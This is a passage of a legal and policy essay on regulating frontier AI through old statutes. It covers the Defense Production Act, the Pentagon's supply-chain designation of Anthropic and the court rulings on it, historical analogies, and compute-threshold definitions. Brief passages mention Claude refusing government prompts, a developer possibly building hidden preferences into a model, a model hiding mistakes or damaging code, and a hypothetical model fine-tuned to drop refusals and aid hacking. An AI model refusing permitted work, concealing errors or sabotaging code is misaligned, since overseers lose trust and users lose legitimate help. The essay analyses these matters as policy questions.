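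A company can't be sure before training whether a model will have such abilities, yet the order also required reports on planned models. The order therefore set a provisional test based on computation. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold BIS later adopted for its export category, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, the best-known model of the time, took about a fifth of the higher threshold, so the duty was aimed at the next generation of models.

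Section 705 covers information the President considers "necessary or appropriate" for administering the Act, and it expressly includes studies of whether American industry can support national defence. Commerce had used it for decades to survey industries, and in 2011 made telecommunications companies list the foreign equipment in their networks. The government reasoned that the armed forces and their suppliers would come to depend on frontier models, so officials needed to know which ones existed, who controlled them and whether they were reliable.

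Critics in industry and Congress objected that the Act exists to secure enough goods, while the order required reports on whether the goods were dangerous. They also saw a continuing duty to report as the start of a regulatory system that Congress had never voted for. The first objection is strongest for tests of whether a model can help make a bioweapon, which have little to do with supply. It is weaker for questions about stolen weights or unreliable models, since both matter to a military that uses the model. No developer challenged the requirement in court. If one had, the words "in his discretion" would have helped the government even after the end of *Chevron* deference, and requiring reports is a much smaller power than imposing a tariff.

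The White House announced in January 2024 that it had used the Act to compel reports, including safety test results. BIS ran a pilot survey, and in September 2024 it proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, which it expected to affect no more than 15 companies. The rule never became final. The government didn't publish the reports it received, so outsiders can't judge whether officials learned anything they could act on. The order also gave officials no power to stop a dangerous model. Trump had campaigned on repealing the order and did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

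### Two limits in a contract

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's policy for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system finds and attacks targets without a human decision.

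In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all its restrictions except those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI can do with people's data when they wrote surveillance law. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

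On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth posted that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal determinations followed on 3 March.

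Hegseth never carried out the threat to compel supply, and doing so would have been difficult to defend legally. Title I lets the president give government orders priority, but it is less clear that he can also dictate their terms. Commerce's regulations under the Act let a supplier reject a priority order if the customer won't meet its regular terms of sale, or if the supplier doesn't make the item. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was a regular term. It would have had more trouble claiming that an unrestricted Claude was a different product, because the two limits on the military version were only written terms. The government could also have amended the regulations.

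### Two definitions, seven years apart

Hegseth relied on two statutes. Section 3252 of title 10 dates from the defence authorisation act for 2011. According to Lawfare, a site on national security law, Congress acted after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into classified military networks. Section 4713 of title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and applies to other agencies too. Under either statute, the head of the agency must determine in writing that excluding a supplier is necessary to reduce "supply chain risk" and that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available.

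| Part of the definition | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might act | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| At what stage | Design, integrity, manufacturing, production, distribution, installation, operation or maintenance | The same, plus disposition and retirement |
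| Of what | A national security system | Covered information technology products |
| With what aim or effect | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system's function, use or operation | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the function, use or operation of the products, or information on them |

The 2018 drafters kept most of the older wording but removed the reference to an adversary. They also replaced "subvert" and "degrade" with "manipulate". Unlike "subvert", "manipulate" does not always mean undermining a system, since a pilot can manipulate the controls of an aircraft without intending harm.

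### Judge Lin: a stubborn supplier is not a saboteur

Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation in the Northern District of California, in San Francisco. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on nearly every claim (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*). The Pentagon's main document was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Michael claimed that Anthropic's terms gave the company an "operational veto" and that this met the definition of a supply chain risk.

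Lin read the definition as aimed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". A Senate report had described the provision as a defence against counterfeit parts and malicious code, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions described sabotage by foreign intelligence, terrorists or "other hostile elements". She reasoned that the statute would hardly limit the secretary if a supplier became an adversary by insisting on its terms.

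The evidence of sabotage was also weak. Michael had warned of back doors in a memo, but by then no one disputed that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. The record contained no discussion of less intrusive measures. The risk assessment came from Michael, although the regulations assign it to the under secretary for intelligence.

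Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors had even less support, and the government conceded that no statute authorised it. The Justice Department described the formal designation much more narrowly, telling the court that contractors could still use Claude for non-military work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, from the law firm Wiley. In response to the broader ban, more than a hundred companies had contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. Anthropic expected to lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if all the measures stood.

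### The Pentagon's case

The military has to know that a tool will work before it plans an operation around it, but the behaviour of the model it was buying depends on training that the maker controls. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and these refusals had already stopped government users more than once. In 2025, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude rejected some of its prompts.

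Two incidents made officials more anxious. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders suggested that the Pentagon could call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. He took this to mean that the company was claiming a role in approving military decisions. Later, during a military operation overseas, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude. This left the Pentagon unsure whether the company thought its contract allowed the operation.

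The government conceded that Anthropic couldn't access installed models, but argued that the company could secretly build its moral and policy preferences into the next version before delivering it. Tests might not reveal such a change. The Pentagon also argued that ending its own contracts would not be enough, because Claude could still reach its systems through subcontractors.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes the argument on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He filed the only outside brief on the Pentagon's side in the appeal. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful military uses.

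Anthropic had answers to the particular incidents. The health agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he did not object to the use of Claude in the operation. The Pentagon and its contractors test each new version before using it. The general worry is still reasonable, but it applies to every AI supplier, as Lin pointed out. The worry is a good reason to prefer a supplier that accepts "all lawful uses", and nobody disputed that the Pentagon could choose one.

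### The D.C. Circuit: motive doesn't matter

Challenges under section 4713 go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a financial loss to one company against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war.

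On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, found "ample support" for the conclusion that keeping Claude in military systems posed a risk the statute covers. He relied on the trained restrictions, the refused tasks and the dispute over the overseas operation.

According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, the majority read "manipulate" in the definition to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. Neither word requires a bad motive, so the majority considered what Anthropic does to Claude and ignored its reasons. On this reading, a company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks is controlling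 the model's design, and each refusal denies the user that function.

Judge Henderson dissented. Using the same rules of interpretation and the legislative history, she concluded that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" and "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation once it is willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable.

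The wording supports the majority more than section 3252's would have. It refers to "any person", and "maliciously" modifies only one item in the list. But "otherwise manipulate" comes straight after sabotage and malicious functions, and a general phrase at the end of a list normally covers only things of the same kind as the items before it. The majority's definitions would also cover ordinary business practices. For example, accounting software designed to lock when a subscription lapses denies its use to the customer. The Pentagon can reply that it would still have to find exclusion necessary for national security. That requirement offers less protection if judges defer to the finding, and the majority did defer to the Pentagon's assessments of national security. Henderson's reading is better, though the question is closer than the one Lin faced.

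### Was it punishment for speaking out?

The two courts interpreted different statutes, so their readings of "supply chain risk" can both be correct. But they directly disagreed about how the First Amendment applied to much the same events.

Katsas held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. In a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), he observed that the company had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon had included it in a $200 million contract in July 2025. The Pentagon acted only when the talks failed. Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the same history, because the limits had been in the contract for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, and Hegseth first threatened the designation after the dispute reached the newspapers.

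The refusal and the publicity came at almost the same moment, so timing alone can't show which mattered. Lin had two further pieces of evidence. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael also emailed Amodei about the draft contract to say "we are very close here". That is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage, although an official might keep negotiating in the hope that a deal would remove the risk. Henderson did not rule on the First Amendment question because she had already decided that the statute didn't authorise the exclusion.

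### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that the majority overlooked the Pentagon's own words when it found no retaliation.

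Anthropic's other two arguments are about procedure. Section 4713 normally entitles a supplier to notice and a chance to respond before it is excluded, unless an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. Anthropic objects that Hegseth claimed urgency in a single sentence, and that an American company therefore got less protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations do. The majority had found that the Pentagon did enough by notifying the company promptly and letting it contest the exclusion afterwards.

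Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also faults the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements point to a different kind of threat. The court had apparently not decided the rehearing request by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree to rehear the case. Morse based the prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive. For now, Lin's order bars the designation under section 3252, while the exclusion under section 4713 stands.

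### One broad power, opposite uses

The Biden and Trump administrations both turned to the same text of the Defense Production Act. Biden used it to find out whether models were dangerous, and Hegseth threatened to use it against a developer that considered its own model too unreliable for certain weapons. People who welcomed the broad reading in 2023 because they liked its purpose had no assurance that the next officials would share that purpose.

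Some parts of the Defense Production Act are more dangerous to a developer than others. Section 705 only lets officials collect information, so the worst they could do with it is harass a developer or leak its information. Title I lets them give orders. A safety law that relies on an old power is easier to defend if that power can't be used for much else.

The supply chain ruling may have a greater effect on how developers behave. Katsas counted the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude as evidence of risk, and such training is one of the main ways developers keep models from helping with weapons or crime. Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other suppliers never raised its concerns. A company that wants military contracts now has a reason not to raise them, or at least to keep quiet about its limits. Employees of two competitors, OpenAI and Google, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

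The majority's reading may have one safety benefit, because an agency could exclude a model whose training had made it hide its mistakes or damage the code it was working on, without proving that the developer intended this. Under Henderson's reading, the agency could use section 4713 against such a model only if someone had meant to cause the harm. The agency could still refuse to buy the model, and ordinary procurement rules already let agencies keep some unsuitable suppliers out of subcontracts.

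## What happened when radio, tobacco, greenhouse gases and engineered crops were fitted into old statutes?

American officials were looking for new powers in old statutes long before anyone applied the Defense Production Act to AI. In four earlier cases, officials or judges stretched an existing control by reading a power to license radio telegraphs as a power over broadcasting, "drug" as covering nicotine, "air pollutant" as covering carbon dioxide, and "plant pest" as covering engineered crops. Enough time has passed to see how long each reading lasted, what Congress did, and whether the harm got better or worse in the meantime.

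### Radio

Congress passed the Radio Act in August 1912, four months after the Titanic sank, when radio mostly meant ships and shore stations exchanging Morse code. The act, reprinted in *Radio Laws of the U.S* (1931), forbade anyone to transmit for interstate business without a licence from the Secretary of Commerce, and required the licence to state the wavelengths the station could use. Regular broadcasting to the public began in 1920. Herbert Hoover, who became Secretary in 1921, used the licensing power to decide who could transmit, on which wavelength and at what hours.

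The first company to challenge Hoover was a telegraph company, Intercity Radio, which had sent messages between New York and other cities since January 1920. When its licence ran out in November 1921, Hoover refused to renew it because he could find no wavelength on which it would not interfere with other stations. Van Orsdel (1923), writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for the company in *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co. Inc*. The court relied on the Senate committee chairman, who had told colleagues that it was "compulsory" to grant a licence to anyone who applied, as quoted in Bethel University's *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co., Inc*. Under the ruling, Hoover could still choose the wavelength that would cause the least interference.

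For the next three years Hoover managed largely by persuasion. He called broadcasters to annual conferences, and most accepted the wavelengths he assigned because they also suffered from interference. By late 1925 there was no room for more stations, and he stopped licensing new ones despite the ruling. In December Zenith, a radio manufacturer whose Chicago station was licensed for only two hours a week, moved to a wavelength that the United States had left to Canada, and the government prosecuted. In *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation* (1926), a judge in the Northern District of Illinois found that the Act gave Hoover no power to impose such limits. He added that if it did, Congress would have delegated the power without setting any standard for its use.

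The two courts disagreed about whether Hoover could assign wavelengths. Hoover asked the Justice Department, which told him in July 1926 that he could not. He then announced that he would stop trying. Almost 200 new stations went on the air in the next seven months, and old ones changed wavelength and raised their power as they liked. "With everybody on the air, nobody could be heard," the Supreme Court wrote in a 1943 case. The Federal Radio Commission (1927), which inherited the problem, called the situation "almost hopelessly involved".

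In November 1926 a state court in Chicago applied another old body of law to radio. It ordered a new station to keep away from the wavelength of the *Chicago Tribune*'s station, which it said had acquired something like a property right by using the wavelength first. The economist Thomas Hazlett has argued that such rulings could have restored order, and that Hoover gave up his powers readily because he expected disorder to push Congress to act. The first claim is hard to test because Congress intervened that December, limiting broadcasters' licences to 90 days and making applicants give up any claim to own a wavelength.

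The Radio Act of February 1927 then created a commission with express power to classify stations and assign frequencies, as *General Electric Co. v. Federal Radio Commission* describes. Congress acted seven months after the Justice Department's opinion but four years after the Intercity ruling. The historian Kirkpatrick writes that Congress "dithered" while the problem grew. The commission took until late 1928 to move most stations to workable frequencies.

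Radio listeners heard the interference at home, and the broadcasters themselves wanted a regulator. Interference stops when someone turns off the transmitter. A frontier model's ability to help with a cyberattack, by contrast, may go unnoticed until someone uses it, and nobody can switch off stolen copies of its weights.

### Tobacco

The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 defines drugs to include articles, other than food, "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". For decades the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told Congress that this did not cover cigarettes unless the seller made health claims for them. In August 1996 the agency changed its position, citing company documents showing that manufacturers knew nicotine was addictive and controlled the dose. It argued that they therefore intended the effect on the body, which made nicotine a drug and the cigarette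 a device for delivering it.

The rule was fairly mild. It banned sales to people under 18, required shops to check the age of young customers, kept vending machines out of places open to children and restricted advertising. The age limit and the checks took effect in February 1997, but lawsuits held up the rest.

The FDA's decision to regulate cigarettes without banning them became a legal problem. In March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled against the agency by five votes to four in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* Justice O'Connor reasoned that the 1938 Act doesn't let the FDA leave an unsafe drug or device on the market. If cigarettes counted as either, the FDA would have to ban them, yet Congress had passed six tobacco laws since 1965 that assumed people would go on buying them. Justice Breyer dissented, arguing that the Act's definition of "drug" plainly fits nicotine, that the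 law's purpose is to protect health, and that the agency could sensibly conclude that a ban would do more harm than good because millions of addicts would turn to smugglers. Breyer's reading of the definition is more natural, but O'Connor's argument is stronger on the rest of the Act, because the FDA wanted the powers that came with the word "drug" without all of the duties.

Congress took nine years to respond. A large tobacco bill had failed in the Senate in 1998, and later attempts stalled too. In June 2009, President Obama signed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act. It gave the FDA power over a new category, "tobacco products", told the agency to reissue the 1996 rule almost unchanged, and forbade it to ban cigarettes outright. Congress thus adopted the policy that the FDA had tried to achieve by applying the word "drug" to tobacco, and its creation of a separate category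 confirmed that the word had been a poor fit.

The new category covered products made or derived from tobacco, so some sellers of flavoured vapes switched to nicotine made in a laboratory. In March 2022 Congress had to amend this category too, to include laboratory-made nicotine.

Smoking declined while the FDA lacked the power to regulate tobacco. About 36% of American high school students smoked in 1997 and fewer than 20% in 2009, according to the government's school survey, with most of the fall by 2003. Cigarettes had become more expensive, partly because of state taxes and partly because of a 1998 settlement in which the largest manufacturers agreed to pay 46 states more than $200 billion and to stop advertising with billboards and cartoon characters. Teenage smoking might have fallen faster with the FDA's rule in place, but nobody can show by how much. More than 400,000 adults who had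 started smoking long before were still dying from it each year.

By 1996 the government had been warning people about cigarettes for over thirty years, and the product had hardly changed. The FDA had the knowledge to regulate cigarettes but lacked the authority. With frontier models, officials often have to decide before anyone knows what a model can do, and a law passed nine years late would apply to very different products.

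### Greenhouse gases

Agencies usually stretch old statutes themselves, but with greenhouse gases, outside groups pushed a reluctant agency to do it. The Clean Air Act defines an "air pollutant" to include any physical, chemical or biological substance that enters the outside air. In 1999, 19 organisations asked the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit greenhouse gases from new cars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026). They cited a 1998 memo by the EPA's top lawyer supporting their position. In 2003, under a new administration, his successor reached the opposite conclusion in another memo, and the agency refused.

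Massachusetts and 11 other states challenged the EPA's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases and won by five votes to four in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007). Justice Stevens held that the gases "fit well within" the Clean Air Act's "capacious definition" of air pollutant. He distinguished the tobacco case because calling carbon dioxide a pollutant would not force the EPA to ban anything. Justice Scalia objected that this reading would make everything airborne a pollutant, even a Frisbee. It is arguable whether the ruling stretched the definition, since Congress wasn't thinking about the climate when it wrote it but chose words that cover almost anything.

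The ruling didn't itself limit any emissions. Under the Act, the EPA must set standards for cars once it finds that their emissions contribute to air pollution that endangers health or welfare. The EPA made that finding in December 2009 and issued the first standards in 2010. By 2024 it had tightened or loosened them five times as administrations changed.

Extending the reading to factories and power plants was harder. Parts of the Act require a permit for any site that emits more than 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year. Those thresholds work for soot, but for carbon dioxide they would have covered schools and apartment blocks, and the number of sites needing one kind of permit would have risen from fewer than 15,000 to about 6 million. The EPA raised the threshold to as much as 100,000 tons. In 2014 the Supreme Court held that an agency can't rewrite numbers in a statute, but it let the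 EPA limit greenhouse gases at sites that already needed permits for other pollutants. Those sites produced 83% of greenhouse gas emissions from stationary sources, and the agency had wanted to cover 86%. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) describes the case as a defeat. The EPA did lose the legal argument, but it could still regulate nearly all the emissions it had wanted to.

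The EPA lost more in the 2022 ruling, *West Virginia v. EPA*. A 2015 plan would have cut emissions from existing power plants by shifting electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar. The EPA based it on its power to require the "best system of emission reduction". The Supreme Court suspended the plan in 2016, before it took effect, and later held that Congress had not clearly authorised a change of that size. The EPA could still require individual plants to run more cleanly. Justice Kagan pointed out in dissent that the industry had beaten the plan's target without it, largely because gas had become cheap.

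In February 2026 the EPA withdrew the 2009 finding and repealed every greenhouse gas standard for vehicles. Its main argument is that the duty to regulate depends on the term "air pollution", which it now reads as pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure. The 2007 case was about a different term, "air pollutant". The EPA also relies on the major questions doctrine and argues that the standards are futile, citing its own modelling that ending all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would lower global temperature in 2100 by about 0.037°C.

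The EPA says it made no new finding on climate science. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026) replies that deciding vehicle emissions are too small to matter is a scientific conclusion. That reply weakens the EPA's futility argument but doesn't affect its argument about the phrase "air pollution", which the EPA says is enough on its own. To make that second argument, the EPA has to explain why Congress would define a pollutant so broadly and then mean something much narrower by pollution.

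The lawsuits began on the day the repeal was published. Massachusetts has sued with 24 other states and territories, and so have 18 young people. On 5 October the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the repeal and gave the parties 30 days to propose a format for their briefs, according to Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA*. A decision is therefore unlikely before 2027. The Supreme Court, which could eventually hear the case, still has three of the four justices who dissented in 2007 but none of the five in the majority, according to Georgetown Law's *From Massachusetts to Major Questions*.

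In September the EPA (2026) repealed most of its 2024 standards for power plants and proposed to repeal the rest. Jones (2026), in *EPA Power Repeal Tests Clean Air Act Limits*, reports that opponents have sued over that too.

Congress has never settled whether the legal term "air pollutant" covers greenhouse gases. In 2009 the House passed a bill to cap emissions, but it died in the Senate. Members have since proposed bills to add greenhouse gases to the definition and bills to exclude them, but the Congressional Research Service lists none that became law.

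The effect on emissions is mixed. Latitude Media, an energy news site, notes that federal limits on power plant emissions never took effect, which is true of existing plants. The vehicle standards did take effect, and by the EPA's own estimate, repealing them will add 8.3 billion tons of greenhouse gases between 2027 and 2055. That is about four and a half years of emissions from all American transport at the 2022 rate.

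The permit system failed because millions of buildings emit carbon dioxide. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a licensing scheme for them wouldn't have that problem. The climate responds to emissions accumulated over decades, so nineteen years of legal argument were harmful but not immediately disastrous, whereas a dangerous model could do its damage within a single administration.

### Engineered crops

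In 1986 the White House decided that genetically engineered organisms needed no new statute. Under its Coordinated Framework, the FDA would deal with engineered foods, the EPA with plants that make their own pesticide, and the Department of Agriculture with the planting of engineered crops. The department relied mainly on a 1957 law against plant pests, meaning insects, fungi, bacteria and other things that damage plants.

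From 1987 the US Department of Agriculture required permission to plant an engineered crop outdoors if its maker had used material from a listed plant pest. This covered crops that are not pests, such as soybeans, because most genetic engineers used a soil bacterium that causes tumours in plants to carry new genes into a crop, and many switched the genes on with a piece of a cauliflower virus. After field trials the company would ask for release from the rules, and the department would agree that the plant was not a pest. Companies put up with this partly because official approval reassured buyers.

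Scotts, a lawn-care company, avoided the Department of Agriculture's rules on engineered plants with a Kentucky bluegrass that survives the weedkiller glyphosate. It made the grass with a device that shoots DNA-coated metal particles into plant cells, and it used genes only from other plants. In July 2011 the department confirmed that the rules did not apply. It also declined to use a separate power, which Congress had strengthened in 2000, to list the grass as a noxious weed.

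Scotts had earlier made a creeping bentgrass that also resisted glyphosate, but it needed permission because it contained genetic sequences from pests. The law therefore treated two grasses with the same resistance differently because of how Scotts had made them. Despite this requirement, the bentgrass escaped from trials in Oregon in 2003, and Scotts later paid a $500,000 penalty. Newer techniques widened the gap in the law's coverage. In 2016 the department told a university researcher that a mushroom edited to resist browning needed no permission.

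The term "plant pest" also limited what officials could do about crops that did fall under the rules. Organic farmers feared that glyphosate-resistant alfalfa would cross-pollinate with theirs and lead to heavier spraying. In 2013 the Ninth Circuit held that these were not plant pest harms. Once the Department of Agriculture had concluded that the alfalfa was not a plant pest, it had no power to keep restricting it.

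The department tried for more than a decade to replace the test, twice proposing a new approach and then withdrawing it. In 2020 it adopted a test based on a plant's new trait, and exempted changes that a breeder could have achieved by conventional means. Farm and environmental groups sued. In December 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco threw out the whole rule because the department had not adequately justified the exemptions, and the older rules, including the original test, came back into force.

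Congress never wrote a statute on growing engineered plants, though in 2016 it required labels on some foods that contain them. That year the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no substantiated evidence that eating engineered crops is riskier to health than eating conventional ones. Most of the damage has come from things the plant pest test doesn't measure, such as weeds that evolved to survive glyphosate. In 2006 unapproved engineered rice that Bayer had inherited from earlier field trials turned up in American exports, and several countries restricted imports. Bayer agreed in 2011 to pay farmers $750 million.

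An engineered grass that has spread is about as hard to recall as published model weights. But the grass differs from its parent plant in one or two known traits, so a regulator can grow both and compare them. A frontier model has no such parent, and its developers often discover abilities they did not intend.

### The four cases side by side

| | Radio | Tobacco | Greenhouse gases | Engineered crops |
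|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old wording | Power to license radio stations (1912) | "Drug" and "device" (1938) | "Air pollutant" (1970, amended 1977) | "Plant pest" (1957) |
| Who stretched it | Commerce Secretary Hoover | FDA | States and campaigners, then the Supreme Court | White House and Agriculture Department |
| How long the reading held | 1921 to July 1926, weakened in 1923 | August 1996 to March 2000 | April 2007 to February 2026, narrowed in 2014 and 2022 | 1987 to 2020, restored in December 2024 |
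| What ended it | Two court rulings and a Justice Department opinion | Supreme Court, 5 to 4 | The EPA itself; lawsuits pending | The department's 2020 rule, which a court then struck down |
| What Congress did | New statute, February 1927 | New statute, June 2009 | Bills in both directions, none passed | No statute on planting; food labels in 2016 |
| The harm meanwhile | Severe interference for months, then recovery | Teenage smoking nearly halved, for other reasons | Vehicle standards in force; no limits on existing power plants | Little sign of harm to health; resistant weeds and an export loss |

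Congress wrote a new law in the two cases where courts took away the agency's power, but not in the two where the agency's reading of the old statute survived for decades. Applying an old statute successfully to something new may remove the pressure to legislate.

Four cases can't establish that claim. Broadcasters wanted the 1927 Act, and Philip Morris, the largest cigarette maker, supported the 2009 tobacco act, so industry backing explains both laws equally well. The 2009 climate bill is evidence against the claim, because the House passed it while the EPA was preparing to use its new power, and some supporters argued that a statute would be better than leaving the matter to the agency. The bill still failed. The 2026 repeal may eventually offer a clearer test, but Congress has had less than a year to respond.

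These histories are also a biased sample, because they are well known only because people fought over them, and a reading that everybody accepts leaves few records. In 1880 an English court held that the telephone was a "telegraph" under an 1869 statute, although nobody had patented a telephone when Parliament passed it. The Post Office kept its monopoly and the point was soon forgotten. Looking only at disputes that reached the US Supreme Court would suggest that stretching old statutes usually ends badly.

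The four cases better support a narrower claim, that applying an old statute to something new also brings in the statute's conditions, whatever the politics. Hoover had to license everyone, the FDA would have had to ban cigarettes, the EPA had to use a threshold meant for soot, and the Agriculture Department could consider only the harms that pests cause. In June 2026 the Commerce Department had the same problem when it applied export law to a flaw in a chatbot's filters and could restrict only foreigners.

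## Do definitions written specially for frontier models avoid the problem?

A legislature that writes a new term for frontier models avoids inheriting rules written for other things, such as a threshold meant for soot or a duty to ban cigarettes. It still has to separate the few models that worry it from thousands of others, preferably before their training is finished. Most drafters have done this by counting the arithmetic operations used in training. A newly written definition can still work badly, as happened with "intrusion software".

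### Four definitions

| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term | General-purpose model with systemic risk | Frontier model | Frontier model | Covered frontier model |
| Test | "High-impact capabilities", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | More than 10²⁶ training operations | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Hacking ability above a level that officials set by testing |
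| Who has duties | Any provider that places one on the EU market | Developers of such models; the main duties need annual revenue above $500 million | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Nobody, because taking part is voluntary |
| Applies from | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | June 2026 |
| Who can move the line | European Commission | State legislature | State legislature | Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) |

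The EU's legal test is whether a model matches or exceeds the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to meet it, but the provider can try to persuade the Commission otherwise. California's SB 53 makes training compute part of the definition, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so a general-purpose model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ falls outside the law whatever it can do. President Biden's 2023 order and the short-lived export category for weights used the same threshold.

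New York's legislature passed its bill in June 2025 with a test based on how much a developer had spent on computing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that replaced this test with one based on revenue and brought the bill close to California's law.

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), does not say how capable a model must be to count. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set that threshold. After consulting other officials, the director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies. Only qualifying models are eligible for the voluntary preview of up to 30 days. Ten days after signing the order, the administration cut off Anthropic's Fable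 5 under export law. The agencies had not yet set the threshold, which was not due until August.

### Three invented models

A hypothetical example shows where these definitions differ. If a chip does 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a dollar buys about 9 × 10¹⁷ operations.

- Model A is a large closed model. A laboratory with $20 billion in annual revenue trained it with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, at a cost of about $560 million.
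- Model B comes from a start-up with $80 million in revenue. The start-up bought a trillion word-pieces of A's answers and trained a smaller model on them with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, for $10 million. B can do most of what A can.
- Model C began as an open-weight model that another large company trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Three people fine-tuned it with 10²² operations, for about $11,000, to remove its refusals and make it better at hacking. Then they reposted it.

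| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Caught | Caught, with full duties | Caught | Only if it scores high enough and the laboratory takes part |
| B | Probably caught | Not caught | No duties, because revenue is too low | Same |
| C | The three people have no duties | The model counts, but the three people have no duties | No duties | Same |

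B is a close call in Europe because, under the AI Act's preamble, the computation used to generate artificial training data counts towards the total, along with the training itself. If A needs 2 × 10¹² operations to produce one word-piece, generating the trillion word-pieces the start-up bought took 2 × 10²⁴, which brings B's total to 1.1 × 10²⁵, above the 10²⁵ threshold. If A needs only a quarter as many, the total is 9.5 × 10²⁴ and the presumption doesn't apply. The start-up's legal position therefore depends on a trade secret known only to A's owner, its competitor.

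New York's original bill counted a model as a frontier model if its developer had made it from the outputs of another frontier model and spent more than $5 million on computing. B would have qualified, but the start-up would still have had no duties, because the bill imposed them only on companies that had spent over $100 million training frontier models.

The three who fine-tuned C have no duties, for a different reason. California adds the original training to the fine-tuning, so C is a frontier model by a wide margin, but a person becomes a "frontier developer" only by using that much computation themselves. In Europe, the one-third threshold for modifiers is almost 7,000 times the computation the three used. So only the company that published the original weights has duties, and it has to foresee what strangers will do with those weights.

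The executive order's definition could in principle distinguish C from the model it came from, because it depends on what a model can do. But the NSA director can only assess models that somebody brings in, and the three people have no reason to bring in C.

### How a number ages

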